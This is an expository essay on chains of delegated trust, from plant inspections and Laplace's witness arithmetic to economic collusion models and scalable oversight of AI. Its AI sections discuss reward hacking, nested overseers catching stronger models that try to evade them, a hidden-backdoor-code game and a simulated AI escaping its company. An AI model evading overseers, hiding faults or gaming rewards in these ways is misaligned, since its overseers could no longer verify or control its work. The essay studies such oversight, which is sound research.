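# Chains of delegated trust where no link can verify the one below it

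## What a chain of delegated trust is

A chain of delegated trust is a line of parties in which each relies on the next for work or information that it cannot confirm itself. Large organisations depend on such chains. For example, a company's board may have to decide whether a chemical plant can wait another year to replace its pipes. The directors ask the head of the chemicals division, who asks the plant manager, who sends a crew to measure how much metal the pipe walls have lost. The crew's readings reach the plant manager as a spreadsheet, the division head as a two-page memo, and the board as one line on a slide. The directors vote based on that line, without having seen the pipes themselves.

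AI supervision can take the same form. Suppose an AI model writes a large program, and a person has to decide whether it is safe to use. The model is more capable than the person, who cannot follow the program in detail. A second model, which is weaker than the first but which the person has reason to trust, reads the program and reports on it. The four positions are then the person, the trusted model, the stronger model and the program. The last position only loosely matches the one in the plant example, because a program produces no report of its own and somebody has to read it or run it.

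The principal is the party at the top, who must act on what the chain delivers. In one case this is the board, and in the other it is the person. Each party in the line is a link. "Below" means further from the principal and closer to the work or the source. Position depends only on who relies on whom, so the crew is below the plant manager, and the stronger model is below the trusted model that oversees it, although most people picture the more capable system on top.

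### Trusting and verifying

Trusting a link means acting on its word. Verifying a report or a piece of work means establishing that it is right by evidence that does not depend on the word of whoever supplied it. A division head who calls the plant manager to ask whether the figures are sound is still relying on the manager's word. Measuring ten of the pipes with a gauge would verify something, at least about those ten. An anchor is a point where someone compares the chain's output with the facts directly. A chain can have anchors at any level, and a chain without one depends entirely on trust.

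Some trust is necessary, because nobody could run a company only on statements they had personally verified. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a Google DeepMind framework for AI systems that hand tasks to one another, sets the more modest aim of matching trust to what the other party can actually do. It also describes the simplest chain with an intermediary, in which A delegates to B and B delegates to C. A cannot directly verify C's work because the two have no direct dealings. Instead, B verifies C's work and passes up a chain of signed attestations, and A checks B's own work and then the signatures.

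Those signatures are a provenance record, which shows who produced, passed on or authorised something. Tomašev and colleagues use them to trace liability back along the chain. The signatures establish who vouched for what, but not whether C's work is right, because A's record can be authentic even if B checked carelessly.

### Why a link fails to verify

A link may have no access to the facts, lack the competence to judge them, or be able to check them but have no incentive or time to do so.

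The board lacks access because the pipes are in another city and the plant manager decides who enters the plant. Intelligence services face a harder version of this problem. Their source may be repeating what a sub-source said, and the service may never learn the sub-source's name. A sub-source is a person whose information reaches the service only through another source. The remedy is to get a person or an instrument to the facts by a route the intermediary does not control. One way is a back-check, an independent repeat of the intermediary's measurement, made to test the intermediary.

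If the directors visited the plant and stood in front of a pipe, they would have access to it but still be unable to judge its condition. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) lists reasons why people struggle to judge the results of an AI system's work: the domain may be extremely technical, as with machine code, highly complex, as with a folded protein, or unfamiliar. The paper also lists delayed effects, such as those of a new gene introduced into an ecosystem, though these arguably belong under access, because no expert can inspect an effect that hasn't happened yet. The remedy for missing competence is to find a better judge or to divide the work into pieces that the present judge can handle. But a better judge's verdict is one more report, so unless the principal can somehow test the judge, the new judge only adds a link to the chain.

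The division head in the example is a trained engineer with a site pass, so she could check the pipes tomorrow. But she has forty plants and a bonus that depends on keeping them running. The bonus creates what economists call a principal-agent problem, in which the party doing the work has different motives from the party who assigned it. A second obstacle is overload. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) observes that human supervision scales badly when an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks with little step-by-step direction, acts faster than a person can review. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, argue that the volume of AI output could overwhelm human reviewers long before the output exceeds what experts could understand. A third obstacle is automation bias, the tendency to rely on automated systems without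 enough scrutiny, which can affect even a reviewer who has the time and a reason to look.

An organisation can respond to these failings by giving each overseer less to oversee, checking a random sample instead of everything, or holding people accountable for what they approve. Bodkin and colleagues propose a version of the third approach, in which the people responsible for a piece of AI research must explain it to an independent auditor without AI help. If they cannot, development of it stops.

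Each of these failures needs a different remedy. Hiring a metallurgist doesn't help a board if the plant manager can keep it off the site, and a site pass won't change the conduct of a division head who already has one. Tomašev and colleagues group missing expertise with missing permission and suggest a trusted third party for both. This works only if the third party has the expertise, the permission, and some reason to use them.

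They also describe a different method, in which several agents check a result and the reward goes to those who side with the majority. This method is vulnerable to shared error, where several links or checkers make the same mistake, so their agreement proves little. If the crew's gauge reads a millimetre too thick and the back-check team borrows it, the two sets of readings will match but both will be wrong. AI checkers built on the same underlying model have much the same weakness.

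### Instructions, reports and two kinds of error

Reports pass up a chain and instructions pass down it, and either can go wrong. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes how instructions can go wrong. A coordinating agent summarises the user's task and gives a second agent only part of it. The second agent then calls a software tool with a credential that identifies the running program but not the user. The resulting action is properly authenticated but is no longer connected to what the user authorised. Tomašev and colleagues add that a link tends to carry out any instruction within a certain range without thinking about it, so small misunderstandings pass down the chain unchallenged.

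An accurate report can mislead if the request behind it was distorted on its way down the chain. Suppose a board asks whether its plant's pipes are safe, but the crew is told to measure the pipes on a list that leaves out the bends, where flow wears the metal fastest. The board then receives correct readings and draws the wrong conclusion about its plant. Measuring the listed pipes again would confirm the readings and miss the problem, so whoever verifies a report also has to check what question it answers.

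A report can be wrong through honest error or deliberate misreporting. A crew may misread a gauge, or it may invent the numbers without taking a measurement. Honest errors are not tailored to the check, and repeating the measurement tends to reveal them unless the repeat has the same fault. Someone who misreports deliberately can tailor the false report to the check they expect, for instance by copying last year's figures and lowering each one slightly. A check that everyone knows about in advance is therefore much better at catching mistakes than lies. Many cases fall between honest error and deliberate misreporting, such as leaving out the one reading that looked odd.

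This distinction depends on intent, which is hard to establish in an AI model. It is more useful to ask whether something has shaped the errors to pass the check. The usual training method can do that without any intent.

### Language models and training by reward

A language model is an AI model trained on large amounts of text to perform tasks such as writing, summarising and translating. In the first and largest stage of training, it learns to predict what comes next in existing text. This stage alone does not produce an assistant. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the later stages, Lambert (2025) gives a model that has completed only the first stage the opening words of a sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006. The model answers George W. Bush, then continues with text about the governor of Florida, plant breeders' rights and the calendar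 for 2009.

Much of the later training uses reinforcement learning, in which the developer has the model produce outputs, scores them, and adjusts the model so that high-scoring outputs become more likely. For some tasks, a program can compute the score. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives mathematics and code generation as examples of such "verifiable rewards", and such a score is close to an anchor for whatever the tests cover. Most requests have no such test, so someone has to judge whether a summary is fair or a piece of advice is sensible. Training needs far more of these judgments than people can supply one at a time.

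Developers fill the gap with a reward model, a model trained to predict how an evaluator would score an output, whose scores are then used to train another model. As *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) explains, some human feedback remains necessary and the aim is to ask for it less often. Lambert sets out the standard procedure. A person sees two answers to the same prompt and picks one. The reward model gives each answer a number, r₁ and r₂, and the difference between the numbers fixes the probability that a person would prefer the first:

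P(first preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^(r₂ − r₁))

If two outputs have equal scores, each has a predicted 50 percent chance of being preferred. A one-point lead raises the higher-scoring output's chance to about 73 percent, and a two-point lead raises it to about 88 percent. Training adjusts the reward model to make the choices people actually made as probable as possible. The developer then uses it to score new outputs from the language model, without a person looking at each one.

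The formula contains no term for truth. If evaluators prefer a confident wrong answer to a hesitant right one, a reward model that reproduces this preference has fully met its training objective. The reward model is in effect another link in the chain, applying the evaluators' judgment to outputs they don't review. Training a system against it also changes which flaws remain. Flaws that lower the score become rarer, those that don't affect it stay, and those that raise it become more common. Leike and colleagues call the last case reward hacking, in which the system collects more reward than its designers intended by exploiting loopholes in how the reward is determined.

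### Why developers expect to need AI judges

Price is one reason. Lambert puts the price of a single human preference judgment in 2026 at a dollar or more, sometimes above ten dollars per prompt, and that of a judgment from a leading AI model at less than a cent. As a rule of thumb, he treats human judgments as noisy but not very biased, and AI judgments as consistent but more biased. Many cheap AI verdicts may therefore share the same error.

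The volume of work can also make it hard to check. *When AI builds itself*, published by Anthropic, reports that by May 2026 Claude models had written more than 80 percent of the code the company was adding to its codebase. Human review had become a bottleneck, and an automated Claude reviewer now reads proposed changes before they are added. AI may eventually produce work that no human expert could judge.

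Scalable oversight refers to methods meant to let weaker supervisors judge the work of more capable AI systems. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) uses the term in roughly this sense. Bodkin and colleagues quote two older definitions. In 2016 Amodei and colleagues described the problem as making good use of a limited amount of human oversight. In 2022 Bowman and colleagues described it as supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the relevant skills. The first definition concerns a shortage of time and the second a shortage of competence, and a method could solve one without solving the other.

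The proposals differ in who checks whom. In debate, two AI models argue opposing answers before a weaker judge. In recursive reward modeling, AI assistants trained on easier tasks help a person evaluate a system trained on a harder one. In nested oversight, a trusted AI model oversees a stronger one. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) describe in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* how this forms a chain, with each stronger model that passes becoming the trusted overseer of the next. The person at the top may have examined only the first model.

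Leike and colleagues compare recursive reward modeling to a company in which every manager evaluates the people reporting to them, up to the chief executive. In their version, the user also intervenes at every level, teaching employees their jobs and managers how to evaluate. That could place anchors throughout the hierarchy. But they expect the user to do a shrinking share of the evaluation as the sequence lengthens, relying on other agents for the rest.

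### Two questions and the evidence on them

Researchers use theory and experiments to study where such chains break and what restores verification. In theoretical models, they can work out how reliability or honesty changes with the length of a chain and the rewards of its members, but a real chain may not satisfy the models' assumptions. In experiments, they can count the errors at each link because they know the right answers. This means they mostly use tasks that somebody could verify, while the hardest cases for AI oversight are tasks that nobody can verify.

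Official inquiries reconstruct real chains from documents and testimony, often down to who read which memo. But governments and companies commission them after disasters, so they are weak evidence of how often similar chains hold. AI developers' disclosures cover the systems at issue, but the developers are themselves part of the chain. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes how little outsiders know about systems that companies use only internally. Field trials, in which researchers introduce a check in some places and not in others, can show whether the check changes what people report. These trials have tested human intermediaries in particular trades and places, and how far the results apply to AI models is debated.

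## How reliability falls as a chain grows

The oldest theory of such chains concerns witnesses. In the late seventeenth century, the philosopher John Locke listed in *An Essay Concerning Humane Understanding* what to weigh when deciding how firmly to believe another person's word, including the number of witnesses, their integrity and skill, and any contrary testimony. He also argued that testimony loses force with each step away from the original fact. An eyewitness gives good evidence of an event, someone who repeats the eyewitness's account gives weaker evidence, and a third person who repeats the second gives weaker evidence still, even if all three are equally honest.

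More than a century after Locke, the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace calculated how fast testimony weakens as it is passed on, which Locke had not done. In *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities* he imagined a story passed along a chain of twenty witnesses. If each testimony has a probability of 9/10, the story at the end has a probability of 0.9²⁰, or about 0.12. Laplace compared this to an object that is perfectly clear through one pane of glass but obscured by several. He thought historians had paid too little attention to the effect, and that many events they took as certain would look doubtful if they allowed for it.

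Multiplying the probabilities like this assumes that no later error will correct an earlier one. Whether that holds depends on how many different stories are possible. In *On the Probability of Testimonies*, a chapter of his main treatise on probability, Laplace worked through the case of a numbered ticket drawn from an urn. Each witness passes the number on to the next, and a witness who gets it wrong picks one of the other numbers at random. A second mistake will almost never restore the right number if there are a million tickets, but it always will if there are only two, because it reverses the first.

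Let y be the chance that the report is right so far, p the reliability of the next witness, and k the number of possible answers. Laplace's rule for adding a witness is then:

new y = p·y + (1 − p)(1 − y)/(k − 1)

The first term covers a right report that the witness passes on faithfully. The second covers a wrong report that the witness corrects by accident. When there are only two answers and every witness is equally reliable, applying the rule n times gives:

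accuracy after n links = (1 + (2p − 1)ⁿ) / 2

For witnesses who are each right nine times in ten, the results are as follows.

| Links | Very many possible answers | Four possible answers | Two possible answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| 2 | 81% | 81% | 82% |
| 5 | 59% | 62% | 66% |
| 10 | 35% | 43% | 55% |
| 20 | 12% | 29% | 51% |

An accuracy figure means little unless one knows what guessing would score. Accuracy in each column falls towards that score, which is 50 percent for a yes-or-no question. The two-answer column has the highest figures, but its last entry, after twenty links, is barely better than a coin toss. A 12 percent chance of having the right ticket out of a million, by contrast, is about 120,000 times better than guessing.

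Laplace knew that his formulas ignored the fact that people are more likely to confuse tickets that look alike, and that a liar may have a reason to name one number over another. He also allowed that monuments and printing slow the decay, though he thought they could never stop it. Copying has improved since then. If each link forwards the crew's original file and corrupts it one time in a thousand, the file arrives intact after twenty links 98 percent of the time. Most of the damage in a long chain comes from links that restate what they received.

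### What a later link can and cannot restore

The general result behind Locke's rule is the data-processing inequality, a theorem of information theory. Call the fact Y, the first report M₁, and the second report M₂, and suppose that whoever wrote M₂ saw only M₁. The mutual information I(Y; M) measures how much a report reduces uncertainty about the fact. Its unit is the bit, which is the amount needed to settle a yes-or-no question with evenly balanced answers. The inequality is:

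I(Y; M₂) ≤ I(Y; M₁)

If each witness is right nine times in ten, a yes-or-no report carries 0.53 bits after one link, 0.32 after two and 0.08 after five. *Destruction is a General Strategy to Learn Generation* (2026) adds that a link can create information, but only information unrelated to the original message. A plant manager who turns two lines of readings into a five-page memo adds something, perhaps including his own opinions, but the board can learn no more about the pipes from the memo than the two lines contained.

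Ao, Gao and Simchi-Levi (2026), in *On the Reliability Limits of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Planning*, apply this reasoning to teams of language models in which one model plans, another does the work and a third reviews it. They compare the team with a single ideal decision maker who sees all the evidence that enters the team and draws the best possible conclusion from it. They prove that no arrangement of the team can do better than this decision maker. For a team in a single line, they also show that the losses add up. If M₀ is the original evidence and Mₙ the final report, and the score is one that penalises a forecast for giving low probability to what turned out to be true, then:

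total loss = I(Y; M₀ | M₁) + I(Y; M₁ | M₂) + … + I(Y; Mₙ₋₁ | Mₙ)

Each term is the amount of information about the fact that is lost between one message and the next. In the yes-or-no example, the first link loses 0.47 bits and the second loses 0.21. No term can be negative, so a later stage cannot recover what an earlier one lost. A term is zero when a stage keeps everything relevant to the decision, so the length of a chain does not by itself determine how much is lost. In practice the losses can be large. When each model saw only the previous model's message, accuracy on four-choice questions fell from 90.7 percent with one stage to 22.5 percent with five.

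The inequality no longer applies once a later link has its own access to the facts. *The Reasoning Trap* (2026), which analyses language models that reason over several rounds, shows that information about the evidence can rise again if a round adds something taken directly from that evidence. Ao and colleagues likewise argue that a reviewer can raise the limit by running a test, but not by only rereading the final message. They tested this with 200 questions about fictional entities that the model could not have known. The model answered 24.3 percent correctly without a lookup tool, about what guessing among four options would give, and 82.7 percent with one. Access to Wikipedia didn't help on general-knowledge questions, where the model scored 90.7 percent without it and 87.2 percent with it.

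People can also check a report against general knowledge, though this is risky. A division head who knows that pipe walls don't grow thicker with age can spot a misprinted reading without visiting the plant. But the same habit can remove a true report that is surprising. Locke tells of a Dutch ambassador who told the king of Siam that water in Holland sometimes froze hard enough to bear an elephant. The king had believed the ambassador's other stories, but decided this one was a lie. If he had been passing the reports on to someone else, he would have left out a true one.

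One objection to applying the theorem to AI oversight is that real readers are far from ideal. The inequality limits what a report contains, and most readers get less out of a report than it contains. A metallurgist may see a pattern of corrosion in figures that the crew copied down without understanding. Similarly, *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) allows for an exception to the claim in its title. When a single model makes poor use of a long text, a well-designed team that divides up the text may recover more of the relevant information, though never more than the text contains. *PACE* (2026) states that the single model should outperform the team if both have the same total reasoning budget and the single model's reasoning does not get worse as the text grows longer.

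This makes the limit much more serious for some chains than for others. An intelligence service that never meets its sub-source lacks access, and it cannot fix that by rereading its reports more cleverly. A trusted AI model that reviews a stronger model's program can read every line, and although it may lack competence, the data-processing inequality does not rule out a better reading of the same lines.

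Ao and colleagues also derive a rule that the system should pass a case to a human reviewer whenever the expected loss from acting on the final report is greater than the expected loss from review, including its cost and delay. Neither the number of stages nor disagreement between them is in itself a reason for review. Somebody has to estimate the remaining risk, though, and a principal who takes that estimate from the chain is still trusting the chain.

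### Control loss in organisations

Oliver Williamson's 1967 article "Hierarchical Control and Optimum Firm Size" uses a similar multiplication to explain why firms do not grow without limit. Williamson defined control as the fraction of a superior's intentions that a subordinate effectively carries out. If this fraction is α at every level, a firm with n levels keeps αⁿ⁻¹ of what the top manager intended. When 90 percent gets through the first hand-off and 95 percent of that gets through the second, 85.5 percent reaches the worker. Williamson called the shortfall control loss, which covers both instructions that change on the way down and information that changes on the way up. In his model, each new level brings more workers under the top manager but reduces the manager's control over all of them, so beyond a certain size, further growth is no longer profitable.

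Removing levels reduces the number of hand-offs but gives each manager more people to supervise. Suppose a firm has a hundred workers. If each manager can supervise ten people, there are two hand-offs between the top manager and the workers, and with α at 0.9 the firm keeps 81 percent of the top manager's intentions. If each manager can supervise only five, the firm needs a third hand-off and keeps 73 percent. But if the extra load on managers in the flatter firm pushes their α below about 0.85, the firm with more levels keeps more control.

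Gordon Tullock and Anthony Downs, who wrote about government bureaucracies in the 1960s, gave a starker example. If each official passes on half of the information he receives, a sixty-fourth, or less than 2 percent, is left after six hand-offs. They meant this as an illustration, not a measurement. The loss also differs from Laplace's, because the officials leave things out but get nothing wrong. Leaving things out is a large part of their job, since no minister could read everything the field offices write. The omissions matter only if the missing material would have changed the decision. By Ao and colleagues' measure, a summary that discards 98 percent of the text loses nothing if the reader's conclusion stays the same.

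Both models assume that each level loses a fixed fraction of the material and that all material is equally likely to be lost. That is doubtful for officials, who have reasons to prefer some news over other news, and it can fail even where nobody has a motive. *Context Is a Pipeline, Not a Window* (2026) traces how evidence moves through AI agent systems, in which software trims the results of each step to fit a limit before a model reads them. What is lost depends on both the trimming rule and how the data is arranged. For example, a rule that keeps the first part of every log will always drop an error message on the last line. A finding that one worker computes but does not pass on is also lost. Such losses repeatedly affect the same kind of evidence, which an average loss rate hides. The design of the pipeline also matters. *The Decomposition Tax* (2026) reports losses of up to 40 percentage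 points at the hand-offs between language models, and compares ordinary pipelines with versions that show later stages the original problem again.

Williamson's model also assumes that nothing systematically compensates for the loss. Real managers try to compensate by visiting the shop floor or telephoning someone three levels down. In the terms used here, they create anchors, and the exponent is then only the number of hand-offs since the last anchor.

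### A chain of AI overseers

Nested oversight raises a different question, because each overseer may have full access to the work and still be outmatched by the model that produced it. Engels and colleagues treat a single step of oversight as a contest. The overseer tries to catch the stronger model doing something it shouldn't, and the stronger model tries to get away with it. Each has an Elo rating, the kind of score that chess federations use to rank players. If G is the overseer's rating and H is the rating of the model it oversees, then:

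P(overseer wins) = 1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400))

This formula has the same form as the reward-model formula, with a different scale. The overseer has a 50 percent chance when the ratings are equal, 91 percent when it leads by 400 points, and 9 percent when it trails by 400.

These ratings measure skill at one particular contest, and a model has separate ratings for catching and for evading. Engels and colleagues relate both to the model's general ability. Below a certain level of general ability, a model is hopeless at the contest. Above a higher level, it has nothing left to learn, like a perfect player of noughts and crosses. They assume that skill rises in a straight line between these levels. The slope shows how much an extra point of general ability adds to catching or to evading. Oversight is easiest when the slope is steep for catching and shallow for evading.

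Two further numbers describe the problem facing a developer. The general gap is how far the target model exceeds the first trusted overseer in general ability. The domain gap is how far the target's rating for evading exceeds the first overseer's rating for catching. The developer can try to cover the general gap in one step, or place models of intermediate ability in between so that each one oversees the next. Every step has to succeed, so the chance for the whole chain is the product of the chances at each step. If both slopes are 1 and the n steps are equal in size, the product is:

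P(chain succeeds) = [1 + 10^((domain gap − general gap + general gap/n)/400)]⁻ⁿ

Suppose the general gap is 800 points and the domain gap is 400. With one step, the first overseer faces the target directly, trails by 400 points and wins 9 percent of the time. With two steps, it first faces a model halfway between itself and the target. This model's evasion rating is 400 points below the target's and level with the overseer's rating, so the overseer wins 50 percent of the time. If it wins, the halfway model then oversees the target, also with a 50 percent chance of winning. The chance that both steps succeed is 25 percent.

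| Steps | Overseer's lead at each step | Chance at each step | Chance for the whole chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −400 | 9% | 9% |
| 2 | 0 | 50% | 25% |
| 4 | 200 | 76% | 33% |
| 8 | 300 | 85% | 27% |
| 16 | 350 | 88% | 13% |

In this example, four steps are best. Smaller steps make each contest easier for the overseer, but its chance of winning each one cannot exceed 91 percent, because it leads by only 400 points even against a model of its own general ability. Once the chance at each step is close to 91 percent, another step adds more risk than it removes.

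The example works because catching is easier than evading for two models of the same general ability. When the two gaps are equal, this advantage is gone, so every overseer meets a model that is slightly better at evading than the overseer is at catching, and each step has a less than 50 percent chance of success. If both gaps are 400 points, one step succeeds 9 percent of the time, two steps 6 percent and four steps 2 percent. Engels and colleagues prove with calculus that a single step is always best in this case. A shorter proof uses x = 10^(gap/400). One step succeeds with probability 1/(1 + x), and n steps with probability 1/(1 + x^(1/n))ⁿ. With more than one step, multiplying out the second denominator gives 1 + x plus other positive terms, so the chance of success is always lower than with a single step.

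Whether nested oversight helps depends on whether overseers have an advantage over equally able models they oversee. If they do, intermediate models can greatly improve the chance of success. In some of the cases that Engels and colleagues computed, using the best number of steps raised it from about 5 percent to about 95 percent. Extra links only add places where oversight can fail when evading it is easier than carrying it out.

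Estimates of the slopes for real systems come from four games played by language models. In Mafia, a party game, a group tries to identify a hidden saboteur; in Debate, two debaters argue before a judge; in Backdoor Code, a model hides a fault in a program and a reviewer looks for it; and in Wargames, a simulated AI tries to escape from the company that runs it. For a target 400 points above the first overseer in general ability, and with the best number of steps for each game, a chain's calculated chance of success was 13.5 percent in Mafia, 51.7 percent in Debate, 10.0 percent in Backdoor Code and 9.4 percent in Wargames. It fell further for stronger targets.

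Debate has by far the highest score, but a judge who picked a side at random would be right 50 percent of the time, and the chain beats that by less than two percentage points. In the other three games, a player who acts at random almost never wins, so 10 percent there is a real but modest achievement.

### How far to trust the calculated chains

Engels and colleagues ran only single contests and calculated the results for chains from them, so no model in the study was promoted to oversee another. The 400-point gap is also an extrapolation, because the fourteen models they used span only 274 points, from 1103 to 1377 on Chatbot Arena. Those ratings come from people who compare two models' answers and vote for the better one, and the votes partly reflect which style people like. All the models date from early 2025 or before. The researchers instructed them to behave deceptively, and a model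 that had acquired deceptive tendencies in training may behave differently.

The slopes may also combine effects that should be measured separately. In the hidden-fault game, stronger models won more often because they more often produced a fault that worked. When the researchers looked only at working faults, those written by stronger models were no harder to detect. A straight line through the win rates would predict growing skill at concealment, but this experiment showed no sign of it.

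A larger problem is that the product formula treats each win as enough to make the losing model the next overseer, although losing does not make a model trustworthy. If a reviewer catches a model hiding a fault in a program, the developer has learned that the model hides faults. Before that model could judge its successor, the developer would have to make it trustworthy some other way, such as retraining followed by a test that it cannot anticipate, and the formula has no term for how well that works.

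Repeated use makes a failure more likely. Engels and colleagues point out that a developer will need to repeat the process many times, and that a single failure might be permanent. A chain that succeeds 99 percent of the time has about an even chance of failing at least once in 69 rounds.

Finally, the formula multiplies the steps' chances of success as if the steps were independent. The researchers acknowledge that dependence between steps could make errors either compound or shrink. When every overseer in a line must succeed, dependence helps if it makes their failures tend to coincide. In the four-step chain above, with a 76 percent chance of success at each step, the chain succeeds 33 percent of the time if the steps fail independently and 76 percent of the time if they all fail on the same occasions.

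### Independent and shared error

Overlapping failures have the opposite effect when checkers work side by side. Suppose three checkers examine the same work, each is right 90 percent of the time, and the principal follows the majority. If their errors are independent, the majority is right 97.2 percent of the time (all three are right 72.9 percent of the time, and exactly two are right 24.3 percent). If they always err together, the majority is right 90 percent of the time, the same as one checker alone, though the principal sees three verdicts in both cases.

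Most real cases lie somewhere in between. Suppose that half of each checker's errors come from a fault they all share, such as a borrowed gauge or the same gap in their training, and that the other half are independent. The shared fault then misleads all three 5 percent of the time, and the majority is right about 94 percent of the time. Adding more checkers cannot raise the majority's accuracy above 95 percent. Experiments comparing language models' errors have found that the models share many of them, so a panel of AI reviewers probably has a similar ceiling.

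Laplace observed that if two witnesses separately report that the same ticket was drawn from a great many, they are almost certainly right, because two liars would be unlikely to choose the same false number. He added that this conclusion is much weaker if the witnesses could have heard one another. The same holds for whole chains. Two separate five-link chains that carry the answer to a yes-or-no question are each right 66 percent of the time, and when they agree they are right 80 percent of the time. But if both chains begin with the same crew member, a mistake by that person will appear in both. *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity* (2026) similarly argues that two language models in a debate cannot systematically improve on a simple vote if they only duplicate each other's information.

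Agreement is also a poor measure of how reliable checkers are, as one of Laplace's own calculations shows. He proposed working out how often judges are right from how often they agree. If a court of three judges is unanimous in half its cases, and the judges err independently, each must be right about 79 percent of the time, and a unanimous verdict about 98 percent of the time. But if two of the judges copy the third, the court is unanimous in every case, and the same equation gives each judge an accuracy of 100 percent. No one could discover the mistake from the verdicts alone. Someone would have to test the judges on cases whose answers are already known.

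## Why intermediaries shade their reports

Laplace's witnesses make mistakes, but none of them gains from a wrong report. In a real organisation someone often does, such as the division head, who has a bonus at stake, or a plant manager who has promised her that the pipes will last. Economists analyse such motives by treating the chain as a game in which each member chooses what to report based on how they expect the others to respond.

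### A supervisor whom the worker can pay

The standard model of a three-person chain comes from the economist Jean Tirole's *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (1985). An agent does the work, a supervisor watches the agent, and a principal pays them both. In Tirole's factory example, the agent makes parts, some of them faulty, and the principal cannot tell which are faulty in time to base anyone's pay on that information. The supervisor inspects a sample and reports how many faulty parts he found.

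If the supervisor and the agent cannot make private deals, the principal can pay the supervisor a fixed wage. He then has no reason to lie, and she can cut the agent's pay when the report is bad. But if they can make private deals, the agent will pay the supervisor to leave out the faulty parts. Changing the supervisor's pay doesn't help, because the two of them can choose whichever report earns them the most in total and share the money. The principal learns nothing however much she pays, and might as well not employ a supervisor. Tirole adds that the supervisor becomes useful if the principal can observe an outcome related to quality and pay him according to it. Customer returns would be one such outcome.

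In Tirole's 1986 model, the supervisor can hide evidence but cannot forge it. *Incentives in Hierarchies* (Mookherjee, 2009) sets out the model's steps, which the following example simplifies. A company hires a contractor to replace ten sections of pipe. Each section costs the contractor $6,000 if the old pipe comes away easily and $10,000 if it has rusted in place. The contractor knows which it is before starting, but the company does not.

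Without a supervisor, a company that wants all ten sections replaced, whether the pipes are loose or rusted, has to pay $100,000, because a contractor with loose pipes can always claim that they are rusted. That contractor makes $40,000 from the company's ignorance. A supervisor sent by the company sometimes finds proof of the pipes' condition and sometimes finds nothing. With proof that the pipes are loose, the company needs to pay only $60,000. The contractor would therefore give the supervisor up to $40,000 to say that he found nothing, and a supervisor on a fixed salary loses nothing by agreeing. To prevent the deal, the company has to offer him at least $40,000 for the proof.

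The company can pay the supervisor a bonus equal to the full $40,000 his proof saves and recover the money through his salary. If he finds such proof on one job in four, the bonus is worth $10,000 per job on average, so the company can offer him $10,000 less in salary per job. A supervisor who doesn't mind risk will accept, and the company loses nothing. But most people want extra pay for an uncertain income.

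The company can also reduce what the contractor gains by lying. Suppose it orders only five sections when the contractor claims rust and nobody has proof. The contractor then gains $20,000 from a false claim, so the supervisor's bonus can be half as large. But when the claim is true, five rusted sections stay in place, so the threat of collusion harms the company even if nobody ever pays a bribe.

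Tirole's central claim is that a hierarchy is more than a series of two-party relationships whose losses accumulate. Williamson's model multiplies a loss at each level, but collusion needs at least three people, two of whom combine against the third. Collusion affects some reports more than others. The contractor and the supervisor both want the company to see proof of rust, so the supervisor will pass it on without a bonus. The company has more reason to doubt a supervisor who says he found nothing.

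Tirole thought most hidden rewards would be favours rather than money. He cited the sociologist Michel Crozier, whose 1963 study of two French state organisations found that foremen usually sided with their workers and told their superiors little. Long relationships make such favours easier to return, which may be one reason organisations rotate officials and hire outside consultants. Concern about who pays the supervisor also motivated an experiment with environmental auditors in Gujarat, India.

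### Messages through a biased go-between

An intermediary may shade a report even without a bribe, because they want a different decision from the one the principal would make. In 1982 Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel published the standard model of this, in which an adviser faces no direct penalty for lying and nobody can check what the adviser says.

Suppose a plant needs between $0 and $10 million of repairs, with every amount equally likely, and only the plant manager knows the figure. The board wants to spend exactly what the plant needs, and the manager wants to spend $1 million more. For each of them, the harm rises with the square of the gap between the amount spent and the amount they prefer. If the board believed whatever figure the manager reported, he would add $1 million to the true one. The board would learn to subtract $1 million, and he would add more.

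A vaguer message can be credible. Suppose the manager says only whether the need is above or below $3 million, and the board spends the average for that range, $6.5 million or $1.5 million. A manager whose plant needs exactly $3 million wants to spend $4 million, which is equally far from both amounts. If the plant needs less, he prefers the lower amount, and if it needs more, he prefers the higher one, so he has no reason to lie. In this example, no message with three or more categories would be credible. If he wanted to spend at least $2.5 million more than the board, no message would be credible at all.

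*Hierarchical cheap talk* (Ambrus, Azevedo and Kamada, 2013) extends the model to a chain of go-betweens, each with their own preferences. If nobody chooses messages at random, go-betweens cannot improve what the principal learns, and their order makes no difference. The paper also shows that the more biased any one of them is, the fewer outcomes are possible.

Suppose the manager's message passes through a division head who wants to spend $2 million less than the board. When she hears "above $3 million", she would like to spend about $4.5 million. That is closer to $6.5 million than to $1.5 million, so she passes the message on. If she wanted to spend $3 million less than the board, she would prefer to spend $3.5 million. She would then report "below $3 million" whatever she heard, and the board would learn nothing.

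A go-between who does choose at random can sometimes help. Suppose a plant's pipes are equally likely to be sound or dangerous, and the board can close the plant, order limited repairs or do nothing. The board loses nothing if it closes a dangerous plant or leaves a sound one alone, 5 if it does the reverse, and 1 if it orders limited repairs in either case. A manager with dangerous pipes most wants limited repairs and least wants closure. If he admitted the danger, the board would close the plant, so he always reports that the pipes are sound. The board therefore ignores him and orders limited repairs every time, losing 1.

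Suppose the division head randomly changes half of the "sound" reports to "dangerous". A "dangerous" report then has only a two-thirds chance of being true, so the board's best response is limited repairs. The manager can therefore admit the danger and get the repairs he wants. When the board hears "sound", it can safely do nothing. Its average cost falls to 0.75 because the false reports have made the manager willing to be honest. The arrangement is fragile because the division head will choose at random only if she doesn't care whether a sound plant gets repairs. Ambrus and colleagues also give a condition under which random messages don't change the possible outcomes.

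Fear of retaliation is another reason for a principal to blur information. Chassang and Padró i Miquel (2014), in *Corruption, Intimidation, and Whistle-blowing*, study an agent who can threaten the monitor. If the principal acts whenever the monitor complains and never otherwise, the agent can tell from her actions whether the monitor complained. She protects the monitor by responding less predictably, but her response then matches what the monitor knows less closely.

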